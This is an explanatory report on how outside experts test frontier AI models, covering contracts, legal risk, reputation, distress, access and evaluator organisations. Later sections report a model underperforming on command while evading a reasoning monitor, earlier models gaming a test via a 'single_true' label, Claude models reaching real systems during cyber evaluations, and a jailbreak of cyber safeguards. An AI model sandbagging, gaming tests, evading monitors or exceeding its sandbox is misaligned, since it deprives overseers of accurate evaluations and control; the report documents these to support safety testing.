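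Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford HAI, wants Congress to create a legal safe harbour for responsible testing. Newser reports that she called for this, and for immediate hearings, after the scandal over sexual images made with xAI's Grok. She told Mithani that some people in Washington see such protection as a favour to large technology companies they think deserve punishment. She recommends a short bill modelled on the REPORT Act of 2024, which extended the time companies must keep reports of child abuse material and passed the Senate by unanimous consent.

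### Which remedies suit which laws?

For illegal images, a defence written into law is the best remedy, because a tester can rely on it in court and a new administration can't simply withdraw it. But someone who wants the images could pose as a tester. Pfefferkorn suggests limiting immunity to a company's employees and contractors, which would cover the experts a developer invites but not independent researchers.

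Britain's list of authorised testers is a stricter response to the same danger. The government can check people before they start, and a suspended tester loses protection for further work. This adds delay and paperwork, which will be harder on a small charity than on Google. Kale and colleagues also want vetted institutions to have a secure way to test models, but they warn that it would need careful rules against misuse and leaks.

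Written assurance from prosecutors would be faster than legislation. Pfefferkorn proposes that the Justice Department publish a "comfort letter" for red teaming, as it did for security research in 2022. She acknowledges that the department could rescind the letter at any time, and that an executive order would have the same weakness. Companies could also make private agreements with the department, but she doubts this would work on a large scale. A comfort letter is still worth having while Congress does nothing, because Thorn's complaint is about uncertainty, and prosecutors could remove much of it.

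A promise not to prosecute would do much less for the former weapons scientist. He would still be bound by his non-disclosure agreement, and the developer's staff would still have no right to receive the secret. He needs a cleared facility, where the government can authorise both the question and the answer. This works less well for illegal images. Thorn already relies on partners who are allowed to store and review them, and Rust-Smith said that waiting for their feedback slows the engineers down.

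Biology testing probably doesn't need new facilities or a broad new legal defence. A developer could ask the Commerce Department for an advisory opinion or an export licence before a project starts, and then limit who reads the virologist's report. It could also pay for her to get independent advice on whether the work is legal, so that she doesn't have to spend her own modest fee on it. In Britain, Parliament could add AI safety testing to the reasonable excuses named in section 58, which already include academic research and journalism.

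## What can taking part cost an expert in reputation and wellbeing?

Even legal testing can damage an expert's reputation or cause her distress. Other scientists may assume that she approves of the model she tested, or that the developer's fee has influenced her opinions. They may associate her with weapons, or blame her if dangerous information leaks. She may look alarmist if she warns the public, or complicit if she says nothing. Testers have described some of these harms, but there is little evidence for the others beyond plausible argument.

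### Relman and the anonymous scientist

In April 2026 several scientists described what they had seen while testing chatbots. The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) drew on more than a dozen conversations that experts shared with the newspaper.

David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, said an AI company had hired him to test a chatbot before its release. One evening in the summer of 2025, the chatbot gave him a plan for a biological attack, including answers to questions he hadn't thought to ask. He was so shaken that he went for a walk to clear his head. The company added some safeguards after his tests, but he thought they were insufficient. He would not name the company because of a confidentiality agreement.

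Relman could criticise the safeguards in public, but his criticism put little pressure on a company that nobody could identify. Journalists couldn't ask it to respond, and other experts couldn't check whether it had since fixed the problem.

A scientist in the American Midwest asked the newspaper not to name him because he feared "professional reprisal". He had asked Google's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, how to make a virus. He thought the answer was partly inaccurate but could still significantly help someone with malicious intent. The newspaper did not report whether he feared his university, a funder, other virologists or Google. It also did not report that Google had invited him, so he may have been testing a public product on his own. His fear is evidence of a reputational risk, but nobody is known to have threatened him, and invited testers may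 not share his fear.

### Seeming to endorse the product

Expert testers are useful for publicity as well as for finding problems. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues observe in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024) that companies often promote new AI products by mentioning that red teams have tested them. OpenAI did so prominently when it announced Sora, its video generator. Ahmad and colleagues list greater public trust among the benefits of red teaming. A company that says a respected virologist tested its model gains credibility from her reputation, even if she advised against releasing the model.

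Organisations face the same problem. METR published *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* to explain that its work with OpenAI, Anthropic and others had been informal pilots and that it did not yet have formal arrangements to evaluate new models.

OpenAI stated in the GPT-4 system card that taking part in the red team was not an endorsement. Testers can cite this statement, and it was easy for OpenAI to make. But few people who see a launch announcement will read the system card, and the statement doesn't reveal whether any particular tester thought the model was safe or was horrified by it.

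Developers would help more by letting each tester add a sentence of her own, such as "I tested the model for five hours and recommended stronger safeguards." A developer unwilling to print objections to its own product could at least report how many of its testers thought the safeguards were adequate.

Some testers have shown their independence by criticising OpenAI in public. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety expert on the GPT-4 red team, told the Financial Times in April 2023 that ChatGPT's new plug-ins risked leaving humans "out of the loop". Plug-ins let the chatbot act through other companies' services, for example by booking a trip. OpenAI had already announced the feature, so criticising it was much easier than disclosing what a confidential test had found. Nathan Labenz, another member of the team, later wrote in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* that the red-team project "wasn't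 up to par" and that only about half of the participants were engaged.

### Public credit, anonymity and university recognition

OpenAI lists the people and organisations that take part in its red teaming, according to Sherwood News. An expert can be publicly named as a tester while her NDA prevents her from sharing her opinion of the model. If the model later causes harm, people will know that she tested it but won't know about any objections she raised.

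Credit still helps some experts, such as PhD students applying for jobs and consultants looking for clients. Gillespie and colleagues write that companies compensate outside experts with "clout", free use of their models and job opportunities instead of money. That claim is too broad, since OpenAI paid many of its GPT-4 testers about $100 an hour, but reputation is clearly part of what developers offer.

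Anonymity would suit someone like the Midwestern scientist better. The developer could describe the testers' backgrounds and fields without naming them, and Ahmad and colleagues include this information among the things a developer might disclose. But readers couldn't check whether an anonymous tester was competent or had a conflict of interest. The scientist's colleagues might also guess who she was from a description as specific as "a microbiologist who has advised the government", because only a small group of experts tests models for catastrophic risks.

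The virologist could decide much more sensibly whether to be named once she has read the final system card. When she signs her contract, she doesn't know what the model can do or how the company will respond to her findings. A developer that let testers withdraw their names after reading the card would have an extra reason to take their objections seriously.

Universities could also reduce the career disadvantage of taking part by treating model testing as professional service, like reviewing papers for a journal. This would matter most to junior academics. A promotion committee would need proof of the work, but a letter from the developer giving the dates, subject and hours would be enough and wouldn't reveal any results. However, recognition from a university wouldn't stop people from thinking that the expert had endorsed the product.

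### Fees and conflicts of interest

Relman has advised the US government on biological threats. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, has consulted for OpenAI and Anthropic. He wants AI companies to block more biological information and share it only with approved users. Governments need advice from people like them, who know both the biology and the models. But if an expert has taken a developer's fee, anyone who dislikes the advice can use the fee as an excuse to dismiss it.

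The fee could also limit what an expert does later. If the virologist joined a government panel on AI and biology, she might have to declare her work for OpenAI and leave the room whenever the panel discussed the company. Her contract might forbid that declaration. Relman couldn't name his client to a newspaper, and it is unclear whether his agreement would let him name it on a government form. An expert forbidden to name the company would have to make a vague declaration, break her contract or turn down the panel.

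A simple contract clause would solve this problem by allowing the expert to disclose the developer's name, the dates of the work and the fee. None of these facts would help an attacker or reveal how the model works. If the developer wanted to keep an unreleased model secret, the expert could declare them in confidence and publish the declaration after the release.

METR avoids the problem by refusing payment. Its *Featured Research* says that it "does not accept compensation" for assessing the risks of AI systems. METR is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, though it still makes significant use of free access to AI companies' models. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, gave independence and trustworthiness as the reasons for this approach. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, she also acknowledged that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives",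 citing the free access as an example. She said METR was open to donations from some employees of AI companies, but it has since tightened this rule and can't accept donations from employees of the leading developers.

METR accepts testing work but refuses payment for it, to protect its independence. This is the best-documented refusal on those grounds, because METR states the policy directly and gives its reasons. Labenz was also unpaid for testing GPT-4, though not out of principle. He had heard that others were getting $100 an hour, but nobody at OpenAI mentioned payment and he never asked.

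It is hard to find named scientists in biology, chemistry, nuclear policy or AI ethics who turned down the work itself to protect their reputation or principles. The New York Times named none, and interview studies of red teamers recruit people who already do the work. Someone who declines a private invitation has little reason to announce it. Thorn has openly held back from some testing, but for legal reasons.

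Apollo Research takes the opposite view from METR on payment. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) explains that it generally asks for a fair market fee, because it wants evaluation to become an established industry. It limits the conflict of interest in other ways:

- it refuses any fee that depends on the result
- it takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate
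- it keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company out of that company's evaluation

METR's policy is more convincing to a suspicious outsider, but it depends on donors. Barnes wrote that fundraising limited METR's hiring, since it had to compete for staff with AI companies whose pay was rising fast. An individual virologist has no donors. If developers expected experts like her to work unpaid, they would lose those who couldn't afford to, and the rest might still soften their reports in the hope of a job. Apollo's rules suit her better, since she could accept a fixed fee, declare it, and refuse work from companies whose shares she owns.

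### Association with weapons and blame for leaks

After testing a model, the virologist might find that a search for her name brings up articles about bioweapons. This would hardly trouble Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert who reviewed some of the conversations for The New York Times. It could be more awkward for a vaccine researcher who has never had to explain to students or foreign collaborators why a company pays her to ask about biological attacks. The Midwestern scientist may have asked for anonymity for a similar reason, but the article gives no details.

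A leak could do more damage. Relman asked the newspaper to withhold the name of the pathogen and other specifics in case they inspired an attack. Esvelt considered some of his conversations too dangerous to share at all. If a transcript like this appeared online, the tester would be an obvious suspect even if it had leaked from the developer, and she would find it hard to prove her innocence.

She could reduce this risk by working only on the developer's system and keeping no copies, and the developer could record who opened each transcript. But without copies, she would have no evidence if she later reported a problem to a regulator and the company denied it. One solution would be for a government institute to keep a sealed copy. The developer would have to trust the institute, but some developers already give government testers confidential information about their safeguards.

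### Alarmist or complicit

An expert who speaks publicly may end up arguing with the company about whether the danger is real. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all told The New York Times that the conversations were not detailed enough to let someone cause harm. Google said its own biologists had reviewed Esvelt's exchanges with Gemini, its chatbot, and found only harmless information that was already public. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said there was an enormous difference between plausible-sounding text and what someone would need to act.

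The companies could be right, since Active Site's laboratory trial found no significant overall benefit for novices. The newspaper showed the conversations to seven specialists, and those it quoted had mixed views. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security found some of the suggested strategies creative and realistic. Gustavo Palacios, a virus expert at Mount Sinai, doubted that an amateur could build a virus but was concerned about experienced users. Google said its newest models would refuse the "more serious" questions, so it evidently thought some answers were worth blocking.

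This kind of argument is difficult for an expert to win because she can't publish the most dangerous parts of the conversation, so the public has to choose between her judgement and the company's. The New York Times wrote that Esvelt, who has warned about synthetic biology for years, is known in his field as "something of a Cassandra", after the mythical prophet whose warnings were true but never believed.

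Independent reviewers could help by reading the full conversation in confidence and publishing a short verdict. The newspaper's seven specialists did roughly this, but a newspaper is an imperfect organiser, especially one that is suing OpenAI. A government institute or a scientific academy would be harder to accuse of bias.

Critics can also accuse testers of helping a company release something it should never have built. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public red-teaming events. They found that these events let the public evaluate finished systems but not shape systems still in development. Invited experts see a model earlier, but still after the company has decided to build it. Gillespie and colleagues report that some people consider red teaming "security theater", a performance that distracts the public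 from a reckless release.

Esvelt answers that companies can't fix problems that no expert has warned them about. This is a good reason to take part if the company acts on the warnings, but some organisations don't welcome bad news. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China whose work involved red teaming. One, who worked for an outside testing firm, had got an AI system to invent stories about weather disasters. The managers first thought the stories might make good publicity, but later angrily ordered the testers to stop because they wanted the team defending the system to win.

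A developer can partly answer the charge of complicity by telling each tester what it did about her findings before it releases the model. A tester who thinks the changes are inadequate can then refuse further work and, if her contract permits, say why. Relman evidently learned enough to judge his client's changes, but his agreement barred him from naming the client.

### Distress from thinking like an attacker

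Relman's reaction is an example of how taking part can harm an expert's wellbeing, regardless of what other people think. A biosecurity expert can tell which parts of a chatbot's attack plan are realistic, and may have spent hours trying to get the chatbot to produce the plan.

In *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of distress among people whose job is to review, label or deliberately generate harmful content. In mid-2023 they surveyed 67 people, including nine red teamers, and interviewed 22, including seven red teamers. Some reported poor sleep, intrusive thoughts, constant alertness, and moral injury, which is the distress of acting against one's own values. One had to read white supremacist blogs to learn how their writers used language. People could also feel worse about themselves as they got better at making a model produce harmful material.

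But on average, the people surveyed rated their sleep between fair and good, and nightmares or intrusive thoughts were rare. Those who spent more hours a week with harmful material tended to sleep worse, though this doesn't prove that the material was the cause.

The red teamers spent a median of 15 hours a week on such material. Members of OpenAI's GPT-5 jailbreaking team each worked about 14 hours a week, but their project lasted ten days. The biologists who tested ChatGPT Agent spent three to five hours on it in total. If distress builds up with exposure, most visiting scientists should suffer less than full-time staff, although a single conversation shook Relman.

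Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) explain in *When Testing AI Tests Us* why red teaming may be harder on people than reading the same material. A content moderator looks at what someone else has made, while a red teamer repeatedly imagines what an attacker would want, persuades the model to provide it and writes down the result. Pendse and colleagues compare red teaming to the work of actors, therapists, conflict photographers and content moderators.

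Knowing that they are interacting with a machine may not fully protect testers from stress. Pendse and colleagues cite an experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a virtual character whenever she answered a question wrongly. Participants showed signs of stress even though they knew she wasn't real. Their reaction was weaker when she communicated only by text, but it was still present. The experiment is evidence of stress during the task and doesn't establish lasting harm.

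Accounts from testers vary. Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong wrote in the Boston Globe in January 2024 that red teaming took "a deep emotional toll". Anthropic surveyed some of its red teamers about their wellbeing, and Pendse and colleagues report that these testers felt positive about their tasks.

This research offers little evidence about weapons experts. Most people in Zhang and colleagues' survey were full-time employees, and the material they described was mainly hate speech, violence, sexual content and self-harm. Ren and colleagues' participants averaged 26 years old, and only one was an external expert. In *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who attack language models, but concentrated on their motives and methods. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) still described research on red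 teamers' mental health as limited.

The papers by Zhang, Gillespie and Pendse and their colleagues also share an author, Jina Suh of Microsoft Research, and the Pendse paper relies heavily on the other two. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent teams. None of these studies measured whether the prospect of distress leads scientists to decline an invitation.

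### Warnings, prepared questions and therapy

The simplest protection is to tell experts what they may see before they agree to take part. Several of the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed had expected easy work and wished they had received better warnings. One suggested asking newcomers what they were comfortable with and offering them other tasks. A developer could do the same for a virologist who is happy to answer questions about failed experiments but doesn't want to plan an attack. It should also pay her in full if she stops early, so she doesn't continue just for the fee.

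Prepared prompts can also help. One red teamer found it reassuring to be able to think, "I didn't come up with this." But using them for expert probing would remove much of the benefit of hiring a specialist, who knows what to ask next when the model gives an interesting answer. A developer could use prepared prompts for the most disturbing scenarios and let experts write their own for everything else.

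Everyone in Zhang and colleagues' survey had access to professional support such as therapy. Five of the nine red teamers had used it, compared with 72% of all respondents. At that rate, only one or two more of the nine would have used it. Those who used professional support generally found it helpful, rating it 3.9 out of 5, while disconnecting from work scored 4.1. One person thought workplace therapy was a waste because the sessions couldn't cover problems outside work, while another valued meeting colleagues who had similar experiences.

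An outside expert may have no such colleagues. According to Pendse and colleagues, OpenAI recognises in its own guidance the need for mental-health resources, fair pay and informed consent, but the virologist may work alone at home and lose contact with the developer when the project ends. Support should therefore continue for some months afterwards. Her NDA should also explicitly allow her to discuss the work with a therapist, because a cautious person might otherwise assume she can't. She could describe what upset her without naming the pathogen or repeating the method.

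These measures are cheap enough to adopt without waiting for better evidence, but nobody knows how well they would work for weapons experts. Zhang and colleagues checked their recommendations in workshops with 14 people who did content work. The workshops could show whether workers liked the ideas, but not whether the ideas reduced distress. A developer could find out more by giving its experts a short questionnaire before the project, immediately afterwards and a few months later, and publishing the combined results.

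## Are experts unwilling, or are they not being asked?

Outside testing can be scarce because experts refuse, or because developers invite few people and give them little access and time. An expert might refuse because of the contract, the law, the fee or the effect on her reputation. The remedy depends on the cause, since sending more invitations achieves little if everyone declines, while a better contract only helps with experts who are invited.

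### What each explanation predicts

The two explanations would leave different traces in a developer's recruitment records.

| Figure | If experts are unwilling | If developers aren't asking |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | Few qualified people answer a well-publicised call | Many qualified people apply, or there is no call to answer |
| Acceptance rate | The developer takes almost every qualified applicant | The developer turns qualified applicants away |
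| Unfilled places | Projects start short of people, even after the fee goes up | Projects fill up easily but have few places |
| Repeat participation | People test once and decline the next invitation | The same people return and newcomers rarely get in |

The most useful figure would be the share of qualified people who decline a specific invitation, along with their reasons, though no single figure would settle the matter. A call for experts could attract a thousand applicants, none of whom has worked with the relevant virus. If a developer keeps using the same experts, it may be ignoring newcomers, or newcomers may be unwilling to take part.

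The available figures are poorly suited to testing these predictions. Amazon published numbers for each stage of recruitment for its uplift study, but it was recruiting novices. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that 14 outside experts answered a survey on its biology tests and 25 attended a workshop on biological threats. Both figures count only the people who took part, so they don't show how many declined.

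OpenAI's Red Teaming Network is still closed to applications, which is an indirect sign that experts are willing to help. A company struggling to find volunteers would probably have kept applications open, though OpenAI may have been short of a few rare specialists who were unlikely to apply that way.

The evidence on repeat participation is better. Four private red-teaming organisations attacked Astra's safeguards before release, and OpenAI describes its relationships with them as longstanding. OpenAI says testers who work on several launches learn its policies and refine their attacks. That is a sensible reason to keep using the same people, and it fits the view that access is the main limit on participation. But these testers sell red teaming, so their return is weak evidence of whether a university virologist would take part, even once.

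### The evaluators who wanted access in 2024

In 2024 critics complained that AI companies barely used external evaluators. METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023, but seemed to have had no special access to new models since. By "external evaluators" the critics meant teams that had spent thousands of hours building tests and needed a model to run them on. They did not count ordinary red teaming, in which a handful of specialists might each spend about 10 hours with a model.

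The complaint was slightly overstated. Google DeepMind had given outside groups an early version of Gemini 1.5 Pro for several weeks, paid them, and let them turn its safety filters down or off. Some of the groups worked on it full time.

Some of the obstacles were practical. Anthropic had said that working with METR took a lot of engineering support. Someone familiar with the project said that Anthropic was rebuilding the systems that ran its models while the evaluators needed a model that stayed online, and that both organisations kept changing their points of contact. He thought that sharing a model was easy once the system was in place, and proposed that if ten people at a company can use a model, at least one person at METR should be able to use it too. An employee of one developer reportedly gave a different reason in private, saying that outside evaluators were very slow and that the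 company was far better at drawing out what its models could do.

At the time, SecureBio wanted to test models for biological risk before release but had to rely on each company to arrange it, according to one of its staff. By 2025 it was testing unreleased OpenAI models. SecureBio had been willing all along, so the change was presumably in its access.

### One week to test a model

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reviewed what developers were giving outside evaluators as of January. It looked separately at access to the model, information about it, and time.

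Time was the easiest limit to measure. Outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and at most one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days (four weeks) is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found no developer that appeared to have given outsiders more than 20 days. They write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones, so evaluators rely on existing tests, which tend to reveal only obvious problems.

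Evaluators also tended to get black-box access, meaning they could question the model and read its answers, and sometimes its reasoning, but couldn't examine the calculations that produced them. Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had been able to inspect the full internal workings of a private model. The information companies shared could be just as limited. In one case OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, which is much less useful than seeing the results.

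Developers have reasons to limit outside testing. A tester who can see the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word may be able to work out its size and design, which are trade secrets. A tester who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how between them. A malicious tester could use a helpful-only model to plan a real attack. Supervising testers also takes staff time, and a month of testing may delay a release. The developer may change the model so much during that month that the testers evaluate a version the public never gets.

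Charnock and colleagues think developers could manage most of these problems with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts that expire automatically, logs of what each tester opened, and a staff member assigned to look after the evaluators. This is plausible, but they argue from analogy and did not try the methods. They also relied on public documents, so some developers may be more generous in private.

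Charnock and colleagues don't measure experts' willingness. They assume that an evaluator keeps the same number of staff on a longer project, so more weeks mean more hours of expert work. That is reasonable for METR, but more time could affect individual experts differently. A virologist with lectures to give and a laboratory to run can't set aside four weeks, but she could probably find one free afternoon in that time. If the developer offers her only next week, she may have to decline, and the company could then count her as unwilling when she was busy.

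### Who tested the models of 2026?

Outside evaluators are far more visible in the 2026 system cards than the critics of 2024 would have expected. The table covers four releases, based on OpenAI's cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's cards for its Claude models. The counts are minimums because other groups may also have taken part.

| Release | Outside testers included | What they tested |
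|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (April) | Irregular, US CAISI and UK AI Security Institute | Cyberattack skills |
| | Apollo Research | Deliberate underperformance in tests |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June) | METR | Ability to automate AI research |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | UK AI Security Institute | Attacks on practice networks |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | SecureBio | Biological knowledge and safeguards |
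| | Irregular | Cyberattack skills |
| | UK AI Security Institute | Whether the model's reasoning can be monitored |
| | Gray Swan | Resistance to instructions hidden in web pages and files |
| | Four unnamed private organisations | Jailbreaks |

Developers are asking outsiders to test their models, but they often ask the same ones. Of the seven organisations named, the British institute tested three of the four releases, and Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, tested two. CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

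Even when a developer recruits many testers, some may have too little time. The UK institute told OpenAI that its limited time with Astra reduced the depth of its analysis. It could not complete the tests in which the model acts through software tools, so it was less sure how Astra might evade monitoring in practice. OpenAI did not say how many days the institute had.

The UK institute had a different problem with GPT-5.5, because it could not properly test the final version. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute found a universal jailbreak for the model's cyber safeguards after six hours of expert red teaming. OpenAI said it had dealt with the jailbreak, and that its own external red-teaming campaigns had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the article,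 concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release, though he did not claim that it was dangerous.

Hashim doesn't explain why the institute couldn't run the test, so OpenAI may not have been at fault. Recruiting more experts would not have helped, because the institute already had people who could break the safeguards in an afternoon. They just didn't get a chance to try again on the repaired version.

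All this evidence concerns organisations, whose staff have already chosen this work. The biological threat workshop is more informative about individual scientists. OpenAI persuaded 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders, including virologists and synthetic biologists, to spend two days discussing what a more dangerous future model might do and which tests would detect it. That is 50 days of expert time, far more than the ChatGPT Agent panel gave, so senior people evidently do come when OpenAI asks. But discussing threats with colleagues is closer to ordinary academic life than spending an evening getting a chatbot to plan an attack, and someone who would happily attend a workshop might still refuse to test a model.

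### When a developer sends its testers away

Developers can also drop testers who are willing to continue. Nathan Labenz, who thought the GPT-4 red team was poorly run, has said that OpenAI removed him from it after he took his concerns about the model to a member of the company's board. He says OpenAI objected that he had been discussing the project with outsiders. If he had, the company had an ordinary reason to remove him, since it was trying to keep an unreleased model secret. If it really removed him for going to the board, other testers might reasonably conclude that raising an alarm would get them removed too. His account alone can't settle which it was. But Labenz wanted to keep testing, so his departure isn't evidence that experts are unwilling.

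The largest recent interruption to testing came on 23 July 2026, when Anthropic stopped all cyber evaluations for reasons unrelated to any individual tester. It had begun reviewing records of its evaluations that day and found signs that Claude might have reached the real internet. A week later it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models had been running without their usual cyber safeguards so that testers could measure their full ability, and an outside evaluator's test environment had mistakenly been left connected to the internet.

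Anthropic restarted its internal tests after a brief pause, but Reuters reported that external tests stayed on hold for several weeks. They had resumed by 31 August, so the halt lasted at most 39 days. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted that OpenAI had also paused some work on its models over safety concerns.

During those weeks the number of willing testers made no difference, because Anthropic would not let them test its unreleased models for hacking ability. It had a good reason to refuse, since a mistake in the testers' equipment had let a model do damage. Charnock and colleagues had discussed a different risk, that testers might leak secrets or misuse a model.

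The conditions for resuming could have a longer effect than the halt. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what it now asks of every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards:

- run the tests in a sealed environment, normally with no internet access, and check the seal before every evaluation
- have the model try to break out first, under close human supervision
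- confirm that each task can actually be solved, since a model facing an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around it
- state in every prompt which targets and actions are allowed
- monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic continuously, and end any run that goes out of bounds

Irregular presumably has the engineers to do this, but a university security researcher with two students might not, even if she wanted to help. The rules apply to partners who run cyber tests on their own systems, so they should have little effect on a biologist typing questions into Anthropic's interface. In cybersecurity, though, they could reduce how many outsiders can take part without changing how many want to.

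### Can automated tests replace the experts?

A developer that could test its models automatically would have less need to ask outside experts. OpenAI already automates much of its search for jailbreaks. One part of that search for Astra used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, not counting the models that carried out the attacks. It found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop software exploits, and OpenAI says it then introduced countermeasures. The four private organisations reported no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

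This comparison between people and machines is unfair. OpenAI's internal red-teamers could often see the model's reasoning and the company's unpublished safeguard policies, while the private organisations saw only which layer of the safeguards had blocked them. The private organisations also used automated methods, and OpenAI doesn't make clear whether it judged both sets of jailbreaks by the same standard. Still, attacking safeguards is the kind of expert work that automation seems most likely to take over, because one program can try an enormous number of prompts and another can check whether the answers break the rules.

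Cybersecurity tests are also easy to automate. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But experts still have to check the target. OpenAI had Astra attack a web browser without human guidance, and after 29 hours it produced a working attack. OpenAI's experts then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, which took Astra another 12 hours to break. Without them, OpenAI might have reported a success against a weaker target than intended. These experts were OpenAI employees, so the episode supports using experts, but not necessarily outside ones.

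Reusable benchmarks save expert time in biology too, and OpenAI still used the Virology Capabilities Test to evaluate Astra. The model got 55.8% of the questions completely right, well above the 31% OpenAI uses to represent a strong human expert. But a test stops being informative once every new model passes it easily. OpenAI is considering retiring two of its four main tests of laboratory knowledge for this reason, and someone would then have to write new ones.

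The replacements require a different contribution from experts. To test whether Astra could help design something new, OpenAI obtained unpublished laboratory results and asked the model to predict measurements it hadn't seen. One set came from an academic who had measured how well proteins from three newly described bat coronaviruses could get into cells carrying receptors from 35 mammals. The experiment used harmless stand-ins for the viruses, which couldn't reproduce. A computer can score the predictions, but people have to decide what score is worrying. OpenAI admits this is difficult and based its provisional limits partly on the survey of 14 experts.

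Automatic scores can also mislead. In an older test, Astra had to pick the one protein in each group of five that would bind to a target, and it scored zero. When OpenAI examined records of the test, it found that some earlier versions of the model had worked out that there was only one right answer from a label in the testing software that contained "single_true". OpenAI has since retired the test.

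A model might also do badly on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately got wrong. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did this covertly. The experiment tested whether Astra could underperform when told to, not whether it would do so unprompted. It's also not clear that a human expert would do better than the monitor. A virologist might notice if a model explained a difficult method perfectly and then failed at an easy one, but she might also take the failure at face value.

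Experts are hardest to replace in judging whether a plan would work outside the computer. SecureBio tested whether the helpful-only version of Astra could get dangerous genetic material past safety screening. One response was the first SecureBio had seen earn full marks on both criteria. SecureBio's experts then raised doubts about the method's efficiency and reliability that the marking scheme could not capture, so its practical feasibility remains uncertain.

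Automation may therefore reduce the number of experts a developer needs while making each of them harder to replace. Hundreds of people can look for jailbreaks, and a program can do some of their work. Very few have unpublished measurements of a newly discovered virus, or enough experience to tell that a plan with a perfect score would fail in the laboratory. If only three laboratories hold the right data and one declines to share it, the developer has lost a third of its options, even if many other scientists are willing to help.

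## Could institutions carry the risk instead of the individual expert?

If very few virologists can tell that a plausible plan would fail in the laboratory, a developer would struggle to replace one who was deterred by a contract clause or a lawyer's bill. An institution could take on some of these legal and financial burdens by hiring the virologist, as an employee or on a short contract, and dealing with the developer itself.

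### What an institution can take over

The institution can sign the developer's contract itself. Its lawyers can negotiate once for everyone who works there and settle in advance whether an expert may name the developer on a conflict-of-interest form or talk to a therapist about the work. The institution also has more bargaining power than a single expert because it can withhold a whole team from the next project. The expert will still have to promise confidentiality, but to an employer that probably wants to publish too.

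It can also indemnify her, which means promising to pay her legal costs and any damages if someone sues her over the work, and it can buy insurance to back the promise. But an indemnity only helps if the institution can pay, and a small non-profit could run out of money defending her against a large developer. Insurers usually exclude deliberate breaches of the law, and no institution can take her place if she is sentenced to prison. Published examples of such cover for people who test AI models are hard to find, so an expert should ask to see the terms before she starts.

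If the work involves official secrets, a government institute can arrange a clearance and a secure place to work, much as the US government did for its nuclear tests with Anthropic. A private evaluator can't grant a clearance.

An institution can publish a virologist's findings under its own name after her colleagues have checked them. If the developer disputes the result, the institution responds, so she doesn't have to argue with the company's press office. The institution can also leave her name out of the report, and readers can still judge the institution's record. But the developer may want to know who has used its unreleased model.

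Other burdens stay with the individual expert. She can't forget a convincing plan for an attack, and a former weapons scientist remains bound to secrecy for life, whoever employs him. Colleagues can make the distress easier to bear. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report, describes four experts at the UK AI Security Institute working together to trick a chatbot into giving instructions for an anthrax weapon. Each could at least talk to three people who had seen the same answers.

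### Specialist evaluator organisations

SecureBio, METR, Apollo Research and Irregular already act as intermediaries of this kind, but there aren't many others. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body formed by leading AI developers, wrote in a report on third-party assessment that few organisations can do the work rigorously and securely.

Having an intermediary doesn't guarantee better terms. Anthropic is developing three levels of access for outside evaluators, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report from October 2026. At the most restricted level, evaluators do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. At the middle level, they get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge publicly. At the deepest level, they get similar publication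 rights and access like an employee's.

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report at the most restricted level. A virologist on SecureBio's staff would have an employer to argue for her, but Anthropic could still stop her from publishing, as OpenAI can under its own contracts. Anthropic may not use that power much. SecureBio has already published a pilot review of the previous risk report, and Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the current review.

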